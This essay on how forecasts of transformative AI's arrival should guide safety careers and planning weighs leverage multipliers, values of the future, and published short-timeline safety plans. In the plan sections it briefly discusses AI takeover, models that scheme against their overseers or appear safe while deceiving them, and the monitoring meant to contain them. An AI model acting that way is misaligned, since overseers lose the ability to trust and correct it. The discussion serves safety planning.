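| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. *Timelines to what?* calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". The years before 2029 move from the lowest rank to the highest, and the years after 2036 move from the highest to the lowest.

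Replacing probability with importance makes the calculation more realistic, but it also makes it less clear what the multipliers apply to. Greenblatt's reasons for higher leverage depend on when AI arrives, whereas the shares depend on when people make decisions. Suppose AI arrives in 2031 and its effects depend mainly on a law passed in 2028. The law counts towards the period before 2029, but other people have until 2031 to take an interest in the problem, so it isn't obvious that work on the law should get the full multiplier of 3.

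A planner can avoid that difficulty by applying the same multipliers to the probabilities of arrival. Ord divided Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast by presidential term, and so into almost exactly the same periods, with chances of 28%, 35%, 13% and 24%. Applying the multipliers to these chances gives weights of 60%, 25%, 9% and 6%. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2030, but with these multipliers he would have had good reason to spend most of his effort preparing for arrival before 2029.

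According to the essay, the AI safety field as a whole may already be close to the split in the table. If so, the weights are a reason to keep roughly the present balance, not to move many more people onto work aimed at early dates.

### Whether to take a master's degree

*Timelines to what?* applies the method to someone choosing between an entry-level policy job and a master's degree in public policy. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028. It would make the person 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036, after which the rest of their career would matter more than the degree. The example assumes they would otherwise be equally effective every year.

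For someone who plans around a single date, such as transformative AI arriving at the end of 2033, the two options are equal. Going straight to work gives seven years at the ordinary rate, and taking the degree first gives five years at 1.4 times that rate, which is also worth seven. With a spread of arrival dates, taking the degree is barely better.

Greenblatt's importance shares favour the degree a little more. The student loses the 15 points for the period before 2029 but gains 40% on the next two periods, which are worth 25 and 20 points. That adds 18 points, so the total is 63 with the degree and 60 without.

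The multipliers reverse the result. The student now loses 44 points by missing the period before 2029 and gains only 17 from the 40% boost to the next two periods. The student would do better to start work at once, less well qualified, while there are still few people doing it.

It doesn't take a multiplier as large as 3 to get this answer. With a multiplier of $m$ on the years before 2029, and before rescaling, the student loses $15m$ points and gains 18. The degree is therefore worth taking only if

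$$m < \frac{18}{15} = 1.2.$$

The degree is still the better choice if effort before 2029 counts 10% more than later effort, but the job is better if it counts 30% more. At the essay's multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to be as good a choice as the job.

The low threshold is useful because the multipliers are very uncertain. They are based on the median answers to an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, which asked a slightly different question. The essay describes this reuse as crude and says the multipliers may well be totally wrong, though the arguments for a higher ratio seemed about as good as those for a lower one. The true figure could be less than half of 3 without changing this student's decision. The decision would change if early effort had no extra leverage, which some people think is the case for certain kinds of work.

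The answer also depends on how much a beginner can do in two years. A new graduate in a first policy job may spend much of that time learning how the office works. If they are only half as effective before 2029 as they would be later, they give up $7.5m$ points instead of $15m$ by missing those years, and the break-even multiplier rises to 2.4. The job is still the better choice at a multiplier of 3, by 22.5 points to 18, but a modest error in the survey figure could now reverse the decision. An experienced official who could influence policy from the first week would lose much more by going back to university.

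## Does effort really count for more if AI arrives early?

The usual reasons for giving early effort extra weight concern how much people can do to prevent a catastrophe. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue in their January 2026 Forethought note that how much good this prevention would do also matters. Preventing a catastrophe does more good if people would go on to use the future well, and their chance of doing so may depend on when AI arrives. People who have longer to prepare may also have more money, more colleagues and a better idea of what to do.

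### Three dates

MacAskill and Taylor compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

If transformative AI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American AI companies very likely builds it first, and the AI then improves quickly, mostly through better software. Governments have signed no binding agreements about it. People who work on AI safety have plenty of money, thanks to investments in AI companies, but too little time to spend most of it.

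By 2035, China has a substantial chance of being ahead of the US, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Governments will have some experience with AI, since systems as good as those of early 2026 will have had nearly a decade to spread through offices and ministries. By 2045, the US and China are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers will have had almost 20 more years to think, and AI will probably take longer to get from automating research to superintelligence.

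### Survival and what comes after it

Suppose there is a 70% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently seize control from people. Suppose also that a future without a takeover is worth 0.2, on a scale where 0 is a future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is then $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$.

A project that raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 70% to 75% adds $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$. A project that leaves that chance at 70% but raises the value of the future from 0.2 to 0.22 adds $0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.014$. MacAskill and Taylor call the gain from lowering the risk of takeover "takeover impact" and the gain from improving the future "trajectory impact".

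A good outcome requires both avoiding an AI takeover and having a good society afterward, so a gain in one has to be multiplied by the level of the other. Saving people from AI does little good if they then spend the rest of history under a dictator, and even a brilliant constitution is useless if AI takes over before anyone adopts it.

A footnote in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, gives the general formula. Let $P$ be the chance of avoiding takeover and $K$ the value of the future if people do avoid it, with a subscript 0 for the default and 1 for what happens with extra effort. The gain is

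$$P_1K_1 - P_0K_0 = (P_1 - P_0)K_0 + P_1(K_1 - K_0).$$

Doing both projects in the example gives $0.75 \times 0.22 = 0.165$, a gain of 0.025. That is 0.001 more than the sum of the two separate gains, because the better future has also become more likely.

People who compare dates only by how much they could lower the risk are therefore assuming that $K_0$ is the same at every date.

### What a future without takeover is worth

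To estimate $K_0$, MacAskill and Taylor assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best achievable. They then listed four things that have to go right over the next century or so, apart from avoiding takeover, and each of them guessed the chances:

| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
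| No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people have good enough values to start from | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| People reflect well and can bargain with those who want other things | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

Each chance is conditional on everything above it having gone right, so multiplying the four gives the total. MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks values may have to meet a very high standard to be good enough. This difference doesn't affect comparisons between dates, which depend only on the ratios.

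Let $r$ be the amount by which somebody could lower the risk of takeover at a given date. Work for 2027 has more leverage than work for 2035 if

$$r_{2027}K_{2027} > r_{2035}K_{2035}, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{r_{2027}}{r_{2035}} > \frac{K_{2035}}{K_{2027}}.$$

The right-hand side is $0.27/0.21 \approx 1.29$ for Taylor and $0.068/0.044 \approx 1.545$ for MacAskill. Work for 2027 therefore has to cut the risk by about 1.3 percentage points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's, for every point that work for 2035 would cut.

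These thresholds don't account for how likely each date is. A planner who thinks AI is twice as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2035 can halve them. That planner should then prefer work aimed at 2027 even if it cuts the risk by only about 64% as much as work aimed at 2035, using Taylor's figures, or 77% as much using MacAskill's.

One of the published totals is wrong. Taylor's four chances for 2045 give

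$$0.75 \times 0.95 \times 0.55 \times 0.40 \approx 0.157,$$

not 0.14. Her 2035 future is therefore worth about 1.75 times her 2045 future, instead of the published 1.93 times, and work for 2045 has to cut the risk by 75% more than work for 2035 to be as good. (MacAskill's chances for 2045 give 0.042 instead of 0.043, which hardly matters.) The order stays the same for both of them, with 2035 first, 2027 second and 2045 last. The 29% and 54% don't involve 2045, so they don't change either.

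The thresholds considerably reduce the leverage of early work but don't eliminate it. If the multiplier of 3 in *Timelines to what?* covers only the reduction in risk, dividing it by 1.29 or 1.545 leaves about 2.3 or 1.9. Both are above the student's break-even of 1.2, so the job is still better than the master's degree. But both are below a slow-starting beginner's break-even of 2.4, so the degree is now the better choice for that person.

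### Why the middle date comes out best

Taylor prefers 2035 to either of the other dates because of how she thinks power would be distributed. She put the chance that the United States gains a decisive lead over everyone else at 85% in the 2027 world, 55% in the 2035 world and 35% in the 2045 world, and the chance that China does at 10%, 30% and 50%. If China leads, she thinks there is about a 50% chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost everything. If the United States leads, she puts the chance of a coup at 22%, 10% and 7% across the same three worlds, falling because a later world is better prepared and AI probably improves more slowly in it.

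The American danger therefore shrinks from about 19% to 2% between 2027 and 2045, while the Chinese danger grows from 5% to 25%. Together they come to roughly 24%, 20% and 27%. (Taylor entered 25% for the last.)

China gains from delay in this picture partly because a later acceleration would depend more on building factories quickly, which China may do better than the United States. Anyone who doubts that China will catch up, or who thinks an American lead is just as dangerous, should rate 2045 more highly than MacAskill and Taylor do. MacAskill also mentions Taylor's opposing argument that if AI can spread ideas that permanently warp people's judgement, a state that controls information might protect its citizens better than an open society could.

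Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two rows of the table, on values and reflection, which are the hardest to estimate. Taylor called her numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about reflection. Without those two rows, the 2035 future is worth only 4% more than the 2027 future on Taylor's figures and 6% more on MacAskill's. The adjustment therefore matters little to anyone who would be content with a free and peaceful world, even one far from the best possible.

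MacAskill and Taylor don't put much trust in the order either. They first expected later futures to be better, because a sudden arrival seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds after thinking about China. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put 2027 first. If Taylor had written 65% and 58% in the last two rows for 2027, instead of 57% and 50%, 2027 would have ranked first. They consider the method of multiplying by the value of the future more important than the figures.

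### Would waiting bring more resources?

Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, pays for much of the work on AI safety. MacAskill and Taylor say it has grown by 10–25% a year. For the number of people involved, they use Benjamin Todd's estimate of 10–20% growth a year between 2015 and 2020. They put growth in funding at 24% a year up to 2021, excluding $16.5 billion from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed.

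Eight more years at those rates would multiply the movement's resources by between 2.1 and 6. That sounds like a strong reason to aim at 2035, but other people's efforts would grow too. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the growth in technical safety staff at 21% a year, with about 600 people doing technical work in 2025 and another 500 in fields such as policy and advocacy. (It counts the staff of safety organisations, so it misses many academics.)

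Suppose the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to all the work anyone has done, as in Cotton-Barratt's simpler model, and that this total also grows by 21% a year. Somebody whose own resources grow by 25% a year would then have

$$\left(\frac{1.25}{1.21}\right)^8 \approx 1.3$$

times as much influence after eight years. At 10% a year the result is about 0.47, so waiting would cost them half their influence. If governments join in, the total will grow faster still. That would be excellent for the world, but it would make each existing researcher matter less.

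Money for AI safety may now be growing faster than people can use it. Anthropic's seven cofounders hold about $99 billion of its shares and have pledged to give away 80%, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The company's filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. Anthropic also committed another 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Much of this money will go to other causes, such as helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, which is the company's own example for the fund. But many founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), so AI safety will probably get some of it.

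Even a tenth of the founders' pledge would be about $7 million for each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count. Nonprofits are preparing to expand, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, but they can't train experienced researchers in a few months. This supports MacAskill and Taylor's view that the field lacks talent, not money, if timelines are short.

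They suggest that funders with more time could pay for capable AIs to do the research instead, running as many copies as they can afford. They expected this to be possible mainly on longer timelines. It may happen sooner, because METR's report suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic a good deal. If AI can do the same for safety research, funders may be able to pay it to do useful work before the end of 2027.

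People also learn more as time passes. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo asked other researchers when they would have most influence, in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*. One respondent doubted that waiting helps as much as it seems to, because people now know less about what AI will look like if it is far off than if it is close, and would have to wait years just to catch up. The respondent tentatively concluded that the two effects roughly cancel out.

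That reasoning applies best to knowledge of particular AI systems. MacAskill and Taylor are also counting on 8 to 18 more years of progress in subjects like philosophy, mathematics and the design of institutions, which should be useful whatever form AI takes.

### Would a later takeoff be slower?

MacAskill and Taylor expect that the later AI automates research, the more slowly it will improve afterwards. AI can speed up its own development by writing better software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software is the quickest of these to improve, and AI will probably automate it first, so an early acceleration would come mostly from better software. Also, if each improvement is hard to find, full automation would come later and progress afterwards would be slower.

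AI could instead arrive late and improve suddenly, with little warning. Suppose researchers get stuck for 15 years while factories keep making chips. When somebody finds a better method, it could immediately run on an enormous stock of existing computers.

A slower takeoff would give institutions more time to respond and let safety researchers use well-controlled AIs for longer. But governments and philanthropists would get the same warning and the same AIs, so they would be more likely to solve the problem without any particular person's help. A slower takeoff would therefore make a later world safer, but one researcher's effort may not count for more there.

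### If the aim is a better future

Work meant to improve the future, such as preventing coups or helping societies reason well, seems to count for more if AI arrives later. Such work matters only if people avoid AI takeover, and MacAskill and Taylor think that is more likely with a later arrival. Their main doubt is that today's models learn first from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to give human values, and AI that arrives in 2045 is more likely to be trained some other way.

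They give no figures for this, but Greenblatt and Lifland's poll estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe imply some. Greenblatt's estimates make the same improvement to the future worth 26% more if AGI comes in the 2030s than if it comes before 2030, and 49% more if it comes after 2040. Lifland's estimates give increases of only 13% and 25%.

These advantages are modest. Even on Greenblatt's figures, the advantage for the latest period would disappear if people could do a third less to improve the future in that period.

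Effort might well count for more if AI arrives early, because safety researchers could later lose their influence. Many now work at or alongside the leading AI companies and can get even unusual concerns heard, such as whether AI systems might be conscious. If a government took over AI development, they would probably find it harder to reach the people in charge, and harder still if the leading project were Chinese. On the other hand, researchers have studied some dangers in depth only in the last few years, including coups carried out with AI's help, and another decade might show them much better ways to prevent them. MacAskill and Taylor couldn't tell which effect would be larger, so they recommend later dates only tentatively.

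The paper discusses access under this kind of work, but access matters at least as much for preventing takeover, where it is a reason to favour early dates. A researcher who invents a better way to monitor AI next spring may know the people who could install it, though those people could still ignore the advice.

Of the arguments against concentrating on short timelines, Ryan Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the one about better futures. It depends on two claims: that a large share of all effort should go towards better futures, and that such effort has more leverage later. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but says he is very uncertain.

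### When an early arrival looks hopeless

Pessimists have a different reason to plan for later, which Delaney calls playing to your outs. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, takes the phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a player who is far behind will usually lose by trying to limit the damage, and so should play for the cards, or "outs", that could still win. Someone who thinks an early arrival is almost hopeless might plan for a later one because the extra time could still make success possible.

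The S-shaped curve behind this argument appears in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue about computer security. One character wants to rescue a badly run drone company and hopes good advice might raise its chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. The other replies that effort usually multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that makes success five times likelier only lowers them to 200,000 to 1. The chance of success is still practically 0%, so a project that starts at 15% is much more worth helping.

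Here is what happens when a piece of work doubles the odds of success:

| Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Suppose people have a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe if AI arrives in 2027 and a 50% chance if it arrives in 2035. Doubling the odds would raise the first chance to about 18% and the second to about 67%, so it would do about twice as much good in 2035. To do as much good in 2027, work would have to multiply the odds by about 3.3. But if the chances were 50% in 2027 and 90% in 2035, doubling the odds would do about three and a half times as much good in 2027.

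A later date is useful in this way only if success really is more likely then. Ladish warns against relying on "comfortable improbabilities", and a pessimist could easily assume a late arrival mainly because it's less frightening. The argument also doesn't always mean putting work off. Ladish lists searching for policies that might buy more time as one possible way to win, and those policies have to start before an early arrival. Someone who thinks only a slow path is survivable may have more reason than anyone to work on slowing AI down now.

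Others reject the pessimism itself. Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity*, a nearcast, describes how people might avoid catastrophe even without handling AI especially well. If he is right that the chances of this aren't close to zero, extra effort to prepare for early AI is still worthwhile.

### Who should prepare for which date

MacAskill and Taylor think effort to prevent AI takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation is two to ten years away. They think people who already know the field and can start immediately have the most leverage at the near end of that range. They find it plausible that such people can cut the risk by 30–50% more in the 2027 world than in the 2035 world, enough to make up for the lower value of a future in which AI arrives early.

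They wrote that in January 2026, when the end of 2027 was almost two years away. By December 2026, it is less than 13 months away. An engineer at an AI company can still change which safeguards its next model has, but someone who first has to learn the subject and find a job will have little time left to be useful. For newcomers, the range now starts closer to 2029.

MacAskill and Taylor say funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because they need time to find good uses for very large sums. They say people trying to improve the future beyond takeover should focus on dates more than ten years away, such as 2045.

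Delaney thinks staff at leading AI developers and in key government roles should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. Many people in the field are still junior and will have much more influence in ten years. Some work, such as certain international agreements, has to happen in sequence, so the people who are best at it have to hope AI arrives later. Anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to safety advocates may do better to prepare for AI to arrive after that administration leaves office.

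On the other hand, he argues that it's easier to switch from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the reverse, because someone who finds out AI is further off has time to make a new plan. He admits this doesn't hold for work like building a community, which nobody can rush at the end.

Delaney tentatively suggests that people focus on their 30th percentile date, which falls in quite different years for different forecasters. For full automation of AI research, that date is about spring 2029 in Greenblatt's forecast from before November, and 2027 in the latest forecasts from Lifland and his colleagues. For transformative AI, it is around 2033 in Ord's forecast. Delaney meant the 30th percentile as a rough guide for the whole field. An engineer at an AI company should aim earlier and a high-school student later, even if they have the same forecast for when AI will arrive.

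## What does a short timeline change in a safety plan?

Suppose an AI company is convinced it will build AGI by 2027. It promises to follow an outside adviser's safety plan but won't delay its work by more than three months. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) tried to work out what the adviser should recommend.

Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive people. He published the plan in January 2025 because he had seen hardly any detailed ones and thought AI was becoming too capable for companies to carry on without them. He defined a short timeline as one in which an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027 with no loss of ability. His own median estimate was 2027, so he was planning for the date he expected. He thought people with later medians should still give this timeline more than about a 10%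 chance, which he considered enough to need a plan.

### What fits into two or three years

Hobbhahn thought it reasonable to assume there would be no breakthroughs in so little time. Researchers would have better versions of today's safety tools, but no tool good enough to rely on alone. AI would still work in broadly the same way, the United States and Britain would pass no major new laws, and nobody would be willing to stop racing.

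He then asked what people would have to achieve at a minimum. They would need to keep the most powerful models from being stolen and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research wasn't successfully scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of it. He hoped that this AI could then do a hundred years' worth of human safety research in less than one year.

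The plan has two layers. The first contains what Hobbhahn considered indispensable, mainly ways to watch and contain AI that may be scheming, along with better tests and security. The second contains improvements to current training methods, more openness about companies' plans, a culture that puts safety first, and basic research into understanding and supervising AI. Hobbhahn wanted the basic research to continue, but thought working out the fundamentals first was "too risky of a bet". He compared the whole plan to adding brakes to a car without even considering seat belts or airbags.

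The date also made him lower some of his standards. He would have liked AI companies to take safety as seriously as a military organisation might, but thought they probably couldn't change that much in time. He therefore thought they should plan for a poor safety culture, for example by restricting what most employees can do. He also didn't think a company could implement all the strictest security recommendations within two or three years.

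Some of those security measures take years to develop, though, so a company that wants them in 2027 has to start before they seem necessary. A short timeline can therefore lead planners to start slow work earlier as well as to leave it out of the plan.

Other parts of the plan depend less on the date than on what companies are willing to do. Hobbhahn wanted them to keep using AI that reasons in readable language, even if ordinary work then cost twice as much and high-stakes work five times as much. He admitted that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not accept the extra cost either.

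### Whether governments stay out

A reader called Akash liked the plan but pointed out that it leaves nearly everything to the AI companies. He thought it was reasonable to assume that governments won't react in time, but that this assumption excluded work that might make them react, or react well. He suggested writing a second plan for 2027 in which governments do most of the work. It might include demonstrations of dangerous AI, briefings for senior officials, and detailed proposals that officials could use if they suddenly became alarmed.

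Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see such a plan. Writing his own had helped him decide what mattered most, and he thought writing one might help people who work on government policy in the same way.

A short timeline may leave no time for ordinary lawmaking, but governments can act quickly after a shock. Akash's example was the Patriot Act, which the United States passed within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

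Another reader thought that if governments and the public became frightened enough, the United States and China might agree on a treaty within a few weeks to a year. Officials in that much of a hurry mostly use existing proposals, so a short timeline favours policy work that is ready to use.

### The same year with a different government

Nikola Jurkovic, who had led workshops on preparing for short timelines, made his own plan for 2027 at about the same time. His median estimate for the arrival of AGI, which he defined as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, was the end of 2027. Unlike Hobbhahn, he expected the American government to take close control of the AI companies in late 2026.

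This changed his advice a good deal. He told people who hoped to work on safety to stay out of debt, avoid drugs and limit unnecessary foreign contacts, because they might soon need a security clearance. He also wanted experts to prepare for a government takeover, so that officials wouldn't have to improvise one and wouldn't drive out the people who understood safety.

That was one of four things he thought humanity needed and didn't have. The others were a sensible plan for handing research over to AI, security good enough to keep out hostile states, and a way to get through the international tension without a nuclear war.

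He recommended that individuals join one of the few organisations that would have influence, or become someone their leaders would call for advice. Outside researchers should multiply a project's importance by the chance that an AI company would use the result. A project that is twice as important as another, but has a 10% chance of being used compared with the other's 40%, is worth half as much.

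Jurkovic also told people to skip preparatory steps. He said someone who planned to spend a year at an ordinary software company to earn credentials should consider applying to an AI company straight away. He argued that the only work that mattered was work that had to be done before AGI arrived, because AGI could do the rest.

His dated predictions have had mixed results. For 2025 he predicted scores on several benchmarks, including 85% by the end of June on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems. In February 2026 he wrote that these predictions had been a bit too optimistic and that AI had affected the world less than he expected. By then his median estimate for the arrival of AGI had moved to the end of 2029.

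He also predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would competently do most real software tasks that take a person two hours. This was roughly right, since estimates from METR and Redwood Research together imply that in January 2026 the best model could do typical company work of about that length.

Jurkovic expected that by the end of 2026, AI would manage coding tasks that take several days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, though, and people had to step in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Jurkovic was right about the length of the tasks, but perhaps not about how independently AI would do them.

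The government takeover he predicted hasn't happened. In September OpenAI was still deciding for itself whether to pause or release its models, and was asking for a law requiring companies to report their progress towards self-improving AI. His technical predictions have been more accurate than his political one, and his advice about security clearances now looks less urgent than his advice about skipping steps.

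### Planning for any time this decade

Plans from inside the AI companies have tended to use a vaguer date. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman (2024), who led a safety research group at Anthropic, set out what he thought the company would need to do. He was not making commitments on its behalf. He assumed that AI able to replace people in all remote jobs, if it was possible at all, would probably arrive this decade, in a world not wildly different from today's.

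Bowman's checklist divides the work into three stages by what AI can do, without giving a year for each. In the first stage, people prepare. In the second, AI is about as capable as people and does much of the remaining safety research. In the third, AI is far more capable than people. Bowman left that section empty because he hoped the company would have nothing left to do by then.

He included several things that Hobbhahn ranked lower or left out. One was a deep effort to understand what goes on inside models, which he called one of Anthropic's main bets. Another was a small programme on whether AI systems might have interests that deserve protection. He also wanted respected outside organisations to judge whether a company's AI was safe, and considered this the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't address directly.

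Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), has a similar horizon but a narrower choice of methods. Its milestone is AI that can match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers were highly uncertain when this would arrive, but found 2030 plausible. They therefore wanted an "anytime" approach, using measures that a company could quickly add to how it already builds AI. They left out more fundamental research that might take many years, even though they thought it could eventually make AI safer.

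An invented example shows how uncertainty leads to that choice. Suppose one method would halve the risk but won't be ready until 2031, while another would cut the risk by a quarter and is ready now. If there's a 60% chance that AI arrives after 2031, the slow method removes $0.6 \times 50\% = 30\%$ of the risk on average, compared with 25% for the quick one. But there's a 40% chance that the slow method will be ready too late to help. A company that could pay for both should probably do so, and it would still want the quick method ready first.

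Google DeepMind seems to be funding both the work in its safety plan and the basic research that the plan leaves out. Samuel Albanie, who worked on the plan's assumptions, told Filan (2025), in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, that the company's research still had some variety, including approaches that wouldn't make much sense if AI progress sped up a great deal.

In the plan, 2030 is also the limit of how far ahead the researchers felt able to look. Albanie said they chose the year partly because a study by the research group Epoch AI had found that the computing power used to train AI could keep growing at its recent pace until then. He expected the company to revise the plan before 2030 anyway.

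Shah and colleagues left some risks out for other reasons. They excluded what they called structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, so that correcting any one of them wouldn't prevent the harm. Such risks often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI company can't easily create. They also put off addressing the new dangers of superintelligence because they expected these to be easier to deal with once people could see which abilities AI was developing. That expectation depends on AI improving without sudden jumps and on safety research speeding up along with it.

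Relying on measures that fit current systems is also risky, because a very different kind of AI could replace those systems. The researchers accept that many of their plans would then no longer be appropriate. If AI progress stalls instead, much of the research will matter less, but there will also be less danger.

### Deadlines for early 2027

By 2026 Anthropic had set deadlines for much of its safety work. It lists them in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, described in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February. In the roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its AI could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. The company expects to have met most of the roadmap's goals by then.

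By 1 January 2027, the company wants AI to investigate suspected cyberattacks with little or no human help, and to search records of its own AI development for signs of theft or sabotage. It also plans to publish a proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies, and either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. Its broadest security goal isn't due until July 2027, so the AI this work is meant to protect could plausibly arrive several months before the goal is met.

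The short timeline has already changed the order of Anthropic's security work. In the spring, Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of a prototype research environment with extreme security by 15 May. It then moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could improve ordinary security first. It also doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within the next year or two, when powerful AI might arrive. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the first phase and would soon run some models in isolated environments. The project was delayed by a few months, and the doubts now look too pessimistic.

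The October roadmap has no dated goal for alignment, the work of making sure that AI doesn't cause harm of its own accord. Anthropic had retired its previous alignment goal while it considered which goals would be most effective. Deadlines probably suit engineering, such as building a monitoring system by January, better than research, because a company can't promise a discovery.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a development target rather than a safety deadline, but it gave the company's safety staff 18 months from the September announcement. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself, and that it would slow down or stop if it couldn't protect against the risks. It also hopes the automated researcher will help with safety.

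### Which exclusions follow from the date?

One way to check whether a short timeline is really the reason a plan leaves out some work is to ask whether the planner would put that work back after learning that AI is ten years further away, if nothing else changed.

| Work left out or given less priority | Planner | Main reason | Would ten more years bring it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on basic research | Hobbhahn; Shah and colleagues | Results may take many years | Yes |
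| All of the strictest security measures | Hobbhahn | A company can't finish them in two or three years | Yes |
| Time spent earning credentials | Jurkovic | AI may arrive before they are useful | Yes |
| Major laws and treaties | Hobbhahn | He assumed governments wouldn't act in time | Partly |
| A long pause in AI development | Hobbhahn | He assumed nobody would stop racing | No |
| Structural risks | Shah and colleagues | An AI company can't easily address them | No |
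| New dangers of superintelligence | Shah and colleagues | More evidence will make them easier to study | Not until the evidence arrives |

The preference for work inside leading companies is harder to attribute to the short timeline. An early date favours people who already work there, but Bowman and the Google DeepMind researchers were writing about what their own employers should do, so they would probably have concentrated on company work whatever the date. A government official planning for 2027 might list very different work.

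The case for putting off basic research depends on both the date and how much safety research AI can do later. Hobbhahn, Jurkovic, Bowman and the Google DeepMind researchers all expect AI to do much of the later research. If it can do a hundred years' worth in one year, as Hobbhahn hopes, two years of human research beforehand would add only 2%. If people could instead use those two years to raise the chance that the AI's research is trustworthy by three percentage points, that would be a better use of their time, because it would be worth three years of research on average.

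Leaving basic research to AI works only if people can tell whether to trust the AI without doing that research first. Alignment researchers at Anthropic have written that, ideally, people would understand alignment thoroughly before they had to rely on models capable of sabotaging their work. Otherwise a model might appear safe and still be deceiving them. They think people are unlikely to reach that understanding in time, and even less likely to know if they have. So some basic research can't safely be left to AI, because people need the results to decide whether that AI is safe to use.

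## What does it cost if the early date turns out to be wrong?

Someone who plans for AI in 2027 and turns out to be ten years early will have put off work that takes years to produce results, and the people they warned may no longer believe them. Losing that trust makes the delay more harmful. Toby Ord worries that if AI takes a long time to arrive, people who work on its dangers will have lost much of their influence by then, because so many years will have passed without the changes they talked about.

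### Work that takes years

In his March 2026 essay, Ord lists kinds of work that do a lot of good, but slowly, such as starting a research field, founding an organisation, building a movement, writing a book, getting a doctorate and working up to a senior job in government. Most of these would do less good than quicker work over the next three years, but they may do far more over fifteen.

Ord's examples come largely from his own life. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give a good part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field, and many governments want their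 help. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He now thinks it's one of the best things he has done, because so many people working on those risks tell him it inspired them.

Ord picked these three examples after they had succeeded. Plenty of people have founded organisations that never reached 10,000 members, and all three examples had time to grow because AI didn't arrive first. They are good evidence of how much a slow project can achieve, but not of how often slow projects achieve that much.

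### What is a five-year book worth?

After *The Precipice* came out, Ord thought there wasn't time for another book. He has since decided that he gave this argument too much weight. He allows about five years for a book to have a real effect, including planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, and waiting a year or more after publication for it to have enough influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about one in five. If the book is useless in that case and keeps its full value $V$ otherwise, its expected value is

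$$(1 - 0.2)\,V = 0.8V.$$

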